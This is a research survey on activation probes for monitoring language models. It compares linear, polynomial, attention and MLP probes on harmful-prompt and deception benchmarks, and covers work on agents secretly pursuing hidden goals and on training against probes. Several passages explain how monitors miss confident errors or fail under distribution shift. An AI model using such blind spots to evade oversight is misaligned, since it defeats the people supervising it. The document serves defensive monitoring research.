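In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks planted XORs in a real model, LLaMA-2-13B. Newgas (2025) later tried to explain the results in *Compressed Computation*. Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", some true and some false, and 1,500 similar statements containing "not". Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Each therefore had three yes-or-no features: whether it was true, whether it contained "not" and whether it began with "Alice:".

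Marks took the layer 14 activation at each statement's final full stop, trained logistic regression on 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. With 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, only the test accuracy is informative. Linear probes classified the XORs perfectly or almost perfectly on the test statements.

The XOR of "true" and "contains not" is useful to the model because it holds exactly when the city is in the country, which the model has to compute before it can classify a negated statement. But a probe could also read the XOR of "Alice:" and "not", which has no evident use. Probes could read the corresponding XOR in two variations as well, one with the names at the end of the statement and one with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

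Marks then checked whether the XOR probes were relying on the direction for "not" by subtracting the average activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and doing the same for the statements without "not". This makes the two class averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer detect "not". A linear probe could still read the XOR of "Alice:" and "not", so the XOR had its own direction.

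To test whether any large network would produce such directions by accident, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter matrix, which keeps much of their statistics but destroys what the model learned in training. Probes could still detect "Alice:" and "not", because the same word still produces the same starting vector. On their XOR, however, the probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy of a rule that checks only whether either feature is present. The near-perfect result in the intact model therefore depends on trained weights.

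Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, probably because of how Marks split a small, balanced dataset into training and test sets. If five statements about India are true and five are false, and the training set gets more of the true ones, the test set gets more of the false ones. A probe that has learned to label statements about India as true then does worse than chance. This flaw lowers test scores, so it does not explain the near-perfect ones.

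The finding did not hold in every test. Another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of Amazon product reviews and probed a different, unpublished model on a sample of 100,000. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but the best probe for their XOR reached 75%. The researcher had low confidence in this early result. In a further attempt on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR probes exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. It seems safe to say that large models make many XORs linearly readable in short, formulaic text, but the claim that they do so for any two features is much less secure.

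### Why such directions should break linear probes

XOR directions could help linear monitors because they supply features that a weighted sum cannot compute, but Marks argued that they are also a threat. The argument concerns a probe for a feature a that is trained on data where a second feature b is constant, then used on data where b has changed. For example, a developer might train a probe for truth on statements about geography and then apply it to statements about medicine.

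1. Write A = +1 when a is true and −1 when it is false, and define B in the same way for b. Let X = +1 when exactly one of the two is true and −1 otherwise, so that X = −A·B. Suppose the layer has a separate direction for each of A, B and X, all varying by the same amount.
2. In the training data b is always false, so B = −1 and X = A. The two directions carry identical information.
3. Logistic regression has no reason to prefer either one. With the usual penalty on large weights it shares the weight equally, and the score is A + X.
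4. In use b is always true, so B = +1 and X = −A. The score is A − A = 0 on every input, and the probe is at chance.

Linear probes often generalise. If the argument held as it stands, they would hardly ever do so, because a network encodes many features and some of them will always differ between training and use. In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained only on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements, though transfer from affirmative to negated statements was poorer.

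The reply that best fits these facts is that activations vary less along XOR directions than along the directions for basic features. Suppose the XOR coordinate is k times as large as the basic one, with k below 1. The probe that fits the training data with the smallest weights then gives the XOR coordinate k times the weight as well, so it contributes k² times as much to the score as the basic one. The score is (1 + k²)A in training and (1 − k²)A after b changes. With k = 0.5 it falls from 1.25A to 0.75A, but without noise the probe still classifies every example correctly. Marks's data support the premise. "Not" and "Alice:" varied along the first and third principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), whereas their XOR appeared only from the sixth component or later.

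The same arithmetic suggests why probes decline gradually as data shift. If several features that were constant in training each have an XOR direction with a, each one that changes lowers the score by another 2k². With k = 0.5 and four such features, the score falls from 2A in training to zero once all four have changed. This calculation ignores XORs of three or more features. One unfamiliar property should therefore do little damage to a monitor, but many at once could make it useless.

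Marks and another researcher disagreed about whether this is a new problem. The other researcher considered it ordinary spurious correlation, in which a probe learns something that happens to match the target in training, here a XOR b. Marks accepted that description but thought the practical difficulty was new, because a developer can vary the features that seem likely to mislead a probe but not every Boolean function of every feature. How much this matters depends on k, and it matters little if XOR directions are weak in most models.

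### Where the XOR directions come from

A model might compute XORs because it needs them, for example to handle negation. Early layers might also compute many combinations of features because the ones later layers will use are not yet determined. Marks favored the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with an XOR. A feature for the name "Michael Jordan", for instance, is the AND of a first name and a last name. A probe could add up many such signals. Marks still found this surprising, because the XOR probes were almost perfect and "true" and "banana" seem unrelated.

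Interference between features offers a simpler account. Suppose the network writes a in the direction v_a and b in the direction v_b, but writes a slightly differently when b is present, perhaps because the same attention modules have to carry both. The activation is then

h = a·v_a + b·v_b + ab·δ

where δ is the systematic difference. The last term contains the product ab. If δ points in a direction of its own, a linear probe can read ab from it and form the XOR as a + b − 2ab. Nothing in the network has to use the result. A small δ also explains why XOR directions vary so little.

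Newgas studied a small network in which such products must appear. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* had proposed the task of computing the AND of every pair of features with a single nonlinear layer. Newgas trained a version with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons, fewer than the 4,950 pairs. Each neuron learned one of two weights for every input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no discernible pattern. A neuron outputs its weighted sum plus a small constant, or zero if the total is negative.

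For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four groups by the signs of their weights. The table gives the output of each group with a constant of 0.05, leaving out interference from other inputs.

| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative | a AND b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
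| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Weighting the four groups by 4, −4, −4 and 4 gives AND, and weighting them by 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 gives XOR. Because the four columns are linearly independent, every function of a and b is a weighted sum of them, and the same neurons work for every pair.

This gives a second reason why probes generalise despite XOR directions. Reading the plain feature a takes weights of 4, 8/3, −4 and −8/3, whose squares total about 46, compared with about 267 for the XOR. If the training method penalises squared weights, a probe that could fit its training data with either will favour the plain feature. Newgas notes that a penalty on absolute weights can reverse this preference in some versions of the circuit.

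Training the neurons was not essential, since Newgas found a similar but noisier pattern of readout weights with the first layer frozen at random values. In another researcher's experiment with ten random layers, XORs were readable only when the input repeated each feature many times. Marks's shuffled model may have lacked that repetition, or the noise may have been too great.

Newgas's analysis also predicts that XORs should stop being readable when too many inputs are active. The variance of the error grows with the square of the number of active inputs, and with ten or more active at once, training tended to produce poorer solutions than the circuit, such as a plain sum of the two inputs. A product review activates far more features than a one-line statement about a city, which may be why the XOR of name and sentiment reached only 75%. But the analysis uses a toy model with one clean input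 per feature, so its thresholds are little guide to where the limit lies in a large model.

### When the readout receives only scores

Marks gave the probe a whole activation, but in their experiments on language models, Lee and Kondor trained linear probes for simple properties and then fitted a second-stage classifier, or head, to the probes' scores alone. The head therefore had no access to any combined feature that the network had computed, unless one of the scores happened to reflect it.

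Lee and Kondor first tried this on template text such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." in two Pythia models. The probes for A, B and C were perfect. A linear head on their three scores was enough for "A and B", "A and B and C" and the majority of the three. XOR needed a degree-2 head. Three-way parity needed a degree-3 head, which reached an AUROC of at least 0.999 at every layer they tested, while a degree-2 head reached at most 0.68. They conclude that the required degree depends on the task, not the layer. Their design made this result almost inevitable, because three perfect scores carry the same information at every layer. A linear probe on the full activations might have detected the XOR directly.

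Subject-verb agreement is a more natural interaction. "Dogs run" and "dog runs" agree but "dogs runs" does not, so agreement depends on the number of both words. Lee and Kondor trained 30 probes for grammatical properties and applied them to the subject and verb of each pair, which gave 60 scores per pair. The table shows how well different heads detected agreement (AUROC), along with two baselines that used the raw activations of the two words.

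| Classifier | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on scores | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Complete degree 2, on scores | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Rank-1 degree 2, on scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Linear, on raw activations | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| With products, on raw activations | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

The rank-1 head, which adds a single product of two weighted sums, beat the linear head by 16.8 to 20.0 points. The complete quadratic can represent everything the rank-1 head can, but it did worse because it overfitted. It had 1,830 features and was trained on 4,000 pairs. Its AUROC was at least 0.995 in training and 13 to 18 points lower on the test pairs, while the rank-1 head's AUROC dropped by at most 3 points.

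To prevent the classifier from recognising particular sentences, Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence. The model never processed the two words together, so no layer could have computed whether they agreed. This design guaranteed that the linear baseline would fail on raw activations, so its failure is not evidence that language models do not represent agreement linearly. The results do show how badly a linear head performs when it has to combine evidence from separate runs of a model.

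The linear head's AUROC was 0.74 rather than the 0.5 expected on a perfectly balanced XOR, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones in the data. If 63% of subjects and 63% of verbs were singular, most agreeing pairs would be two singular words, and counting singular words would give an AUROC of 0.74. When Lee and Kondor made the label harder by taking the XOR of agreement with past tense, the linear head fell to between 0.61 and 0.64 and the rank-1 head to about 0.80.

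Other targets left far less room for improvement. The linear head had an AUROC of at least 0.937 for the AND of agreement and past tense. For conjunctions of three properties of one word, such as a plural noun that is an object, degree 2 added between 0.2 and 2 points over degree 1, and degree 3 added at most 0.1. For a single property, whether a word is singular or plural, a complete quadratic probe on the activations of Pythia-70m did no better than a linear one (balanced accuracy of 0.917 against 0.919) and took 44 minutes to train instead of 38 seconds.

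The safety test used the earlier XOR example, in which a chatbot errs by complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Lee and Kondor gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts, each under two system prompts, one strict and one telling the model only to be helpful. A probe on the prompt's activations scored risk with an AUROC of 0.999, and another on the response's activations scored refusal with an AUROC of 0.992. A linear head on the two scores detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.906, and a rank-1 head reached 0.976.

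An AUROC of 0.906 can hide a serious gap in a monitor. If the two scores were exact yes-or-no features, the best AUROC for any linear head would be the largest of four shares: each of the two kinds of mistake among all mistakes, and each of the two kinds of correct response among all correct responses. Reaching 0.906 would then require one kind to make up only about 9% of the mistakes or of the correct responses. If that rare kind was a mistake, such as complying with harmful requests, the head would rank every instance of it below every correct response. Developers who combine the scores of two monitors can add the product of the scores with almost no extra computation. A linear probe on the full response activation might have done better, because by that point the model has processed the prompt and may have computed the mismatch itself.

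### Features that form a circle

Each feature so far has been a yes-or-no property with its own direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found features that need two dimensions. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a few features from a large learned set, and then grouped features with similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

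Engels and colleagues read the circle by fitting a linear map from the activation to two numbers, cos(2πt/7) and sin(2πt/7), where t is the day's number. They then tested whether the models use the circle. In a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer with the one from a prompt about the other day.

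A linear probe can therefore recover both coordinates and answer many yes-or-no questions about the day. A threshold on a weighted sum of the coordinates cuts the circle along a straight line, which separates one run of consecutive days from the rest, so the probe can answer "Is it Monday?" or "Is it the weekend?" It can't answer "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" because those days alternate with others. The answer to that question changes six times in a trip around the week, so by the same count as in Lee and Kondor's circle test, it needs a polynomial of degree 3.

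A linear probe also cannot determine whether two dates fall on the same weekday if its only inputs are the two weekdays encoded as points on a circle, (cos s, sin s) and (cos t, sin t). The natural measure of their closeness is cos(s − t) = cos s·cos t + sin s·sin t. This is a sum of two products, so a rank-1 head would also be insufficient.

These limits apply to the plane of the circle, and other directions in the activation may carry the missing answer. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. They found few interpretable features of this kind and could not say whether more exist. Days and months matter little for safety monitoring, and the researchers did not look for circular features that would matter for it.

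### From planted labels to natural ones

Planted labels are more controlled than the properties developers want to monitor. The features are binary, the four combinations are equally common, and the text is often a template in which little else varies. With so little noise, a linear probe can detect even a faint XOR direction. But the balanced design also removes some signal that a linear probe could use in natural data, where the combinations are seldom equally common.

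The interaction between truth and negation can serve as a check because it arises in ordinary language. *Truth is Universal* (2024) shows that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and along a different one when negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same design on a small Qwen model and splits the two directions into a general part, proportional to their sum, and a polarity part, proportional to their difference. The general part points the same way for both kinds of statement, and the polarity part reverses between affirmative and negated statements.

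In Marks's terms, the polarity part is an XOR direction for truth and negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns both the general part and the polarity part, and on negated statements the polarity part pushes its output toward the wrong label, as in step 4 of the argument. Marks's probes transferred worse from affirmative to negated statements than from "Alice:" to "Bob:", as one would expect if the XOR with negation is strong because the model uses it. A linear probe can avoid this problem if its training data is balanced. *Truth is Universal* trains its classifiers on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so that only the general part predicts the label. But the developer has to know to balance negation, and even then the categories are imperfect, because the model does not treat some statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, as either affirmative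 or negated.

In a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes could not read a naturally occurring XOR. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers first tried to read each square as black or white, which worked with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones. Linear probes succeeded once researchers asked instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour is the XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Choosing a move requires knowing whose disc it is, and knowing its colour as well doesn't help, so the network did not need that XOR.

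The Othello results are evidence against the idea that networks make every XOR linearly readable. They suggest, as a rough guide, that a linear probe is most likely to find an interaction the model needs for its own predictions, such as whether a negated sentence is true. It is less likely to find combinations that matter only to the people monitoring the model. For those, a developer should compare a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations before trusting either.

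## Linear and nonlinear probes compared on safety benchmarks

In tests with planted interactions, adding a single product of features can raise a probe from chance to near-perfect detection. These tests don't show how often such interactions arise in the properties developers want to monitor, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a statement is a lie. On benchmarks with natural labels, nonlinear probes usually beat linear ones by very little, although a few categories and models show larger gains.

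### How a truncated polynomial classifier works

Oldfield and colleagues call their polynomial probe a truncated polynomial classifier (TPC). It adds powers of weighted sums to the score of a linear probe. At degree 2 the score is

s = b + w·h + λ_1(u_1·h)² + … + λ_R(u_R·h)²

where h is the average activation over the prompt's tokens, each u is a direction in activation space and R is the rank, which they set to 64. Degrees 3, 4 and 5 each add another 64 terms with their own directions, raised to the third, fourth and fifth powers.

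Squaring a weighted sum produces products of features. For example, (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², which equals a XOR b when both features are 0 or 1, so one squared term is enough to compute XOR. On Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 dimensions, the linear probe has 5,377 coefficients and the degree-5 TPC has 1,381,889. A complete degree-5 polynomial would have tens of quadrillions of coefficients.

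Oldfield and colleagues train the probe one degree at a time.

1. They fit w and b by logistic regression, as for any linear probe, and freeze them.
2. They add the squared terms, choose the λs and us that minimise the logistic loss of the whole score, and freeze those too.
3. They repeat this for degrees 3, 4 and 5.

Every stage produces a working classifier, so a developer can stop at any degree, and stopping at degree 1 gives exactly the original linear probe. When Oldfield and colleagues instead trained all the degrees together, the versions cut off at a lower degree were unreliable, presumably because the lower terms never had to work without the higher ones.

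The nested design also allows early exit. After each degree, the monitor converts the score so far into a probability. It stops if the probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ, and otherwise computes the next degree. With τ = 0.1, a prompt that the linear probe scores at 0.97 exits immediately, while one scored at 0.6 goes on to the squared terms. On Gemma, early exit with fairly lenient thresholds often matched the full polynomial's performance while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

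Early exit can only correct errors that the linear probe is unsure about. In the earlier example of a chatbot that errs by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, 1% of conversations were harmful requests that it answered. Logistic regression on those two features gives these conversations only about a 0.1% probability of being mistakes, so they would exit as safe at any threshold above 0.001, and the squared term that could correct the error would never run.

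Polynomials also let developers trace a score to pairs of activation values, which Oldfield and colleagues call neurons. In a linear probe, value i contributes w_i·h_i to the score. The squared terms add a contribution from each pair i and j:

c_ij = 2·h_i·h_j·(λ_1·u_1i·u_1j + … + λ_R·u_Ri·u_Rj)

Oldfield and colleagues calculated this attribution for a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, which the probe confidently classified as harmful with a score of 18.11 at degree 2. Two of the strongest pairs each raised the score by only 0.005. The attribution is exact, but it is spread over 14.4 million pairs, and they acknowledge that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a human. The list of pairs also depends on the axes in which the network stores its activations, so rotating the axes and refitting would produce a different list but leave the score unchanged.

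### Small average gains on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to fool safety systems. It has about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. The table gives F1 on the test set as a percentage and includes, for comparison, MLP probes about the same size as the TPCs.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Degree-5 TPC | TPC gain over linear |
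|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Each figure is the average of five training runs with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the random variation from training but not from the choice of test prompts, and one percentage point of accuracy on this test set is only 17 prompts.

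The gap between the training and test data affects scores far more than the form of the probe does. On prompts held out from the training set, the linear probes and TPCs all scored between 95 and 98. On the test set they lost between 9 and 13 points, roughly ten times the gain from the polynomial terms.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the extra polynomial terms. The Llama-3.2-3B figures come from layer 16, but when Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers, both probes did best on held-out training data at layer 12. The linear probe reached a test F1 of 84.62 there and the TPC reached 84.78, so the TPC's advantage fell to 0.16 points. Moving the linear probe from layer 16 to layer 12 helped slightly more than adding four polynomial degrees at layer 16. The features at layer 12 were apparently easier for a linear probe to use.

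Rank-1 TPCs often failed to improve on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend a rank of at least about 32. In Lee and Kondor's planted tests, by contrast, a single product recovered most of what the linear head missed. The improvement on natural prompts therefore probably comes from many weak products rather than one strong one. Polynomial degrees above 5 added little.

### What an average can hide

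The gains were uneven across types of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, the degree-5 TPC was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe in two categories: private information about individuals, and social stereotypes and discrimination. F1 over the whole test set rose by only 1.6 points at that layer, from 86.86 to 88.50.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of performance on rare cases, as with the earlier monitor that was 99% accurate but missed every harmful request the chatbot answered. If a category makes up 5% of the test set, a 10-point improvement in accuracy on that category raises overall accuracy by only half a point.

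Interactions are plausible in both categories. Asking for a shop's address is harmless, but asking for a private person's address may be harmful. Most sentences that name an ethnic group are harmless, and whether one is discriminatory depends on what it says about the group. But the category results don't establish that the linear probe has a blind spot there. In a category with 5% of the prompts, a 10-point gain is eight or nine prompts, and the largest gains among many categories will be partly luck. Retraining the linear probe with several hundred more prompts of the same kind would show whether the problem was a shortage of data.

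Better evidence for the TPC comes from data unlike the training set. Oldfield and colleagues applied the layer 40 probes to ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others. The TPC caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. A different threshold cannot explain an improvement in both, because lowering a probe's threshold to catch more toxic prompts also makes it wrongly flag more of the others. F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with the TPC, a much larger gain than on WildGuardMix itself.

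On a content-moderation dataset from OpenAI, the TPC again improved both rates, though false alarms fell only from 32.6% to 32.0%. These cross-dataset tests cover one layer of one model, so a linear probe at a better layer might have matched the TPC. The datasets were also labelled by different standards, and many of the false alarms concerned sexual or profane text that one dataset's labellers permit and another's might not.

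### Combining tokens and combining features

Changing how a probe combines a prompt's tokens can also make it more flexible, without multiplying any features together. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares six ways of doing this. The probes are meant to detect conversations in which a chatbot's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Every probe first computes weighted sums of each token's activation.

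| Probe | How it combines the token scores |
|---|---|
| Mean | Averages them |
| Max | Takes the highest |
| Last token | Uses only the final token |
| Max of rolling means | Averages over 40-token windows and takes the highest average |
| Softmax | Averages them, giving higher-scoring tokens more weight |
| Attention | Averages them, with weights from a second learned direction |

The attention probe computes

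s = Σ_t α_t·(v·h_t), with α_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_j e^(q·h_j)

where v measures how high the stakes appear at each token and q determines how much that token counts. If the input has only one token, its weight is 1 and the score is v·h, an ordinary linear probe. An attention probe therefore cannot recover an XOR that the network has left uncomputed within a single activation.

An attention probe can represent some interactions between tokens. Suppose "kill" has a value of 2 and "process" a value of −1, and the query vector q gives them attention scores of 0 and 3. The probe outputs 2 for "kill" alone. When "process" is also present, "kill" gets only about 5% of the attention weight, and the output falls to −0.86. McKenzie and colleagues show a similar case with their probe, in which "jammer" had a high value but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the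 prompt as low-stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on conversations that GPT-4o wrote, using activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, mental health posts and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and the leading designs had average AUROCs above 0.91. The last-token probe consistently did poorly. Using activations from the whole conversation therefore improved performance, but attention added little over a plain average.

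A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most high-stakes conversations. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Probes also raised false alarms. One flagged a harmless question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when the word "emergency" was removed. It seems to have missed how "emergency" and "exit" interact, which could be due to the probe's form or to gaps in its training data. The comparison cannot distinguish these causes, because none of the six designs multiplies features within a token. Training data did matter, since adding just 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved performance.

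McKenzie and colleagues also combined a probe with a larger monitor in a cascade. The probe scores every conversation, the larger monitor scores only those with probe scores nearest the median, and the system averages the two scores for these cases. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the larger monitor, a cascade that sent it 40% of conversations performed as well as using Llama alone on all of them. Most combinations outperformed both the probe and the larger monitor used alone, which suggests that probes and language models make different errors. Like early exit, the cascade doesn't correct the probe's confident errors, because a conversation with a very low probe score never reaches the larger monitor.

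### Deception

Linear probes can detect deception well when the test lies resemble the training lies. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) reached more than 90% accuracy on deceptive arguments written by reasoning models, although probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models stayed at chance. They repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions carrying information about deception. The count partly reflects the method, because removing a trained probe's direction usually leaves a difference between the class averages, which the *LEACE* eraser would remove.

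Both kinds of probe do much worse on types of lies that differ from those in their training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the probes' training data and tested them on four datasets of other lies. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.47 and a degree-2 TPC had 0.42, both below chance. On the raw activations of Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged about 0.50 and the TPC about 0.55. Nearly all of the TPC's gain on Gemma came from one dataset, in which models deny knowing how to do something hazardous. Its AUROC there was 0.54, close to chance, compared with 0.35 for logistic regression.

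On Mistral, both types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on this dataset, so they consistently rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. If the direction for deception reverses when the subject is hazardous, that is an interaction between deception and subject, and a polynomial probe could represent it. But it has to learn the reversal from examples, and direct lies about ordinary subjects contain none. **A nonlinear probe can learn an interaction only if its training data show the interaction.**

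Moustafa and colleagues trained a new linear probe on half of the hazardous-knowledge dataset, and it scored 0.94 or more on the other half. This probe read activations from a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", so the comparison changed both the training data and the activations. The result still shows that detecting these lies didn't require a nonlinear probe.

A developer can also use a different linear probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the best single linear probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108. Choosing a probe by type is a form of interaction, because the weight on every feature depends on the type. The 0.108 figure is optimistic because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results. In tests on synthetic data, however,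 matched probes often beat the baseline when the type was known in advance. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the method of combining tokens.

The largest comparison also has a natural XOR in its training data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts and labelled each by whether the model's final reply contradicts its beliefs. In one group of transcripts, the model first answers a question honestly or deceptively, then replies yes or no to a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The final reply is false if the first answer was deceptive and the reply is yes, or if the first answer was honest and the reply is no, so neither the first answer nor the reply determines the label alone.

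Hollinsworth and colleagues tested four probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some AI agents secretly pursue a second goal. After each action, they asked the agent, "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and used the difference between each probe's scores for the two answers. On the larger models except Kimi K3, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another.

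| Probe | Activations it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token, with a separate probe for each layer | 0.89 |
| MLP ensemble | One token, with a separate probe for each layer | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Many tokens and several layers, including products of features | 0.98 |
| Axial probe (a small transformer) | Many tokens and several layers | 0.98 |

The linear results imply that the models had already done much of the work of combining the agent's conduct with its reply. If the activations encoded the conduct and the word "No" or "Yes" only as separate features, swapping one word for the other would change the weighted sum by the same amount whatever the agent had done, and the difference would reveal nothing about its conduct. For the method to work, the network must have represented whether the reply was true. Asking the question probably helps it do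 so, which gives developers a way to obtain a missing feature without making the probe nonlinear. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family.

On Kimi K3, the MLP ensemble beats the linear ensemble by 0.05. Both read the same activations, so this gap isolates the value of nonlinearity fairly well. The further 0.04 gained by the other two probes is harder to explain, because they read more tokens and layers but also combine features in more complex ways. In a separate test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used hints to make models give answers they didn't believe. The two probes that read more tokens and layers consistently beat both ensembles there, so using an MLP on one token did not make up for reading less of the conversation. On political falsehoods by Chinese models, all four probes reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The SHADE-Arena results also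 kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 rows.

### Probes as training penalties

A detector that classifies existing text well might still work poorly as a training signal when a model is trained to lower the detector's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares four detectors used this way. Each uses either raw activations or ReLU features (weighted sums with negative values set to zero), and either one probe or 16. The 16-probe detectors flag a token if any probe fires.

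Several linear probes joined in this way make a nonlinear detector. If one fires when a − b is above 0.5 and another when b − a is above 0.5, together they detect a XOR b exactly. In this comparison, "linear" therefore describes the features but not always the final decision.

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that lacked its refusal behaviour, refitting the detectors as the models changed. They plotted harmfulness against usefulness, which they measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The curves for all four detectors overlapped. Varying the number of ReLU-feature probes from 1 to 64 on Mistral also made little difference.

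Individual versions of the models differed more. On 40 harmful prompts, the Llama model trained against a single linear probe had a harmfulness score of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the one trained against 16 probes on ReLU features scored 0.05. When the researchers instead retrained each detector from scratch after every step, the model trained against the linear probe scored 0.10 and the other scored 0.22. These results are weak evidence that either design has a lasting advantage.

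For honesty, the number of probes seemed to matter more than the type of feature. Qwen3-14B's score on 100 test prompts rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 probes on ReLU features and to 0.75 with several linear probes on raw activations. Several linear probes beat one by 12 answers out of 100, possibly because dishonesty takes several forms, each with its own direction.

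### Could a flexible probe learn the task itself?

Researchers check whether probes are memorising by using control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied them to 25 language models. They assigned each distinct word a random class and kept that class wherever the word appeared, so a probe could predict the classes only by memorising words.

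Li and Subramani trained linear and MLP probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its grammatical form, such as past tense. For grammatical form, accuracy was mostly above 90% and selectivity (accuracy on real classes minus accuracy on random ones) was between 0.4 and 0.6. For base form, accuracy was also high in early layers but selectivity was close to zero, so the probes learned random classes almost as well as real ones. MLP probes were slightly more accurate than linear probes at identifying base forms but less selective, which suggests that part of their advantage came from memorisation.

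Low selectivity is no reason to reject a monitor, which only needs to be right on new inputs. Memorising words is still a risk, as the "emergency exit" error illustrates, but testing the probe on data with different vocabulary, topics and types of harm checks for this more directly than measuring selectivity. Polynomial probes have had mixed results on such tests. After training on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, they transferred better than linear probes to ToxicChat. They had no such advantage on Mistral when trained on Moustafa and colleagues' training lies and tested on the four test sets. The amount of training data may explain some of this difference, since Lee and Kondor's complete quadratic probe overfitted badly on 4,000 examples.

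## Sparse autoencoder features as input to linear classifiers

Polynomial and MLP probes add nonlinear terms to the classifier. Another approach is to keep the classifier linear and improve its input features, mainly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers hoped that each SAE feature would match a recognisable concept, so that a classifier could rely on the few that matter. They have also used SAE features in reward models and reward-hacking detectors. In most direct comparisons, however, linear probes on the original activations have matched or outperformed linear classifiers on SAE features.

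### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on a large collection of activations from one layer, without any labels. It processes each activation h in three steps.

1. The encoder computes one weighted sum per feature, p_i = e_i·h + c_i. There are usually far more features than activation values. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used an SAE with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o.
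2. A selection step sets most of these sums to zero. ReLU does this to every negative sum. Top-k selection keeps only the k largest sums (64 in Tillman and Mossing's SAE), and JumpReLU keeps a sum only if it exceeds a threshold. The results are the feature values z_i.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature: ĥ = z_1·d_1 + … + z_m·d_m + g, where g is a constant vector.

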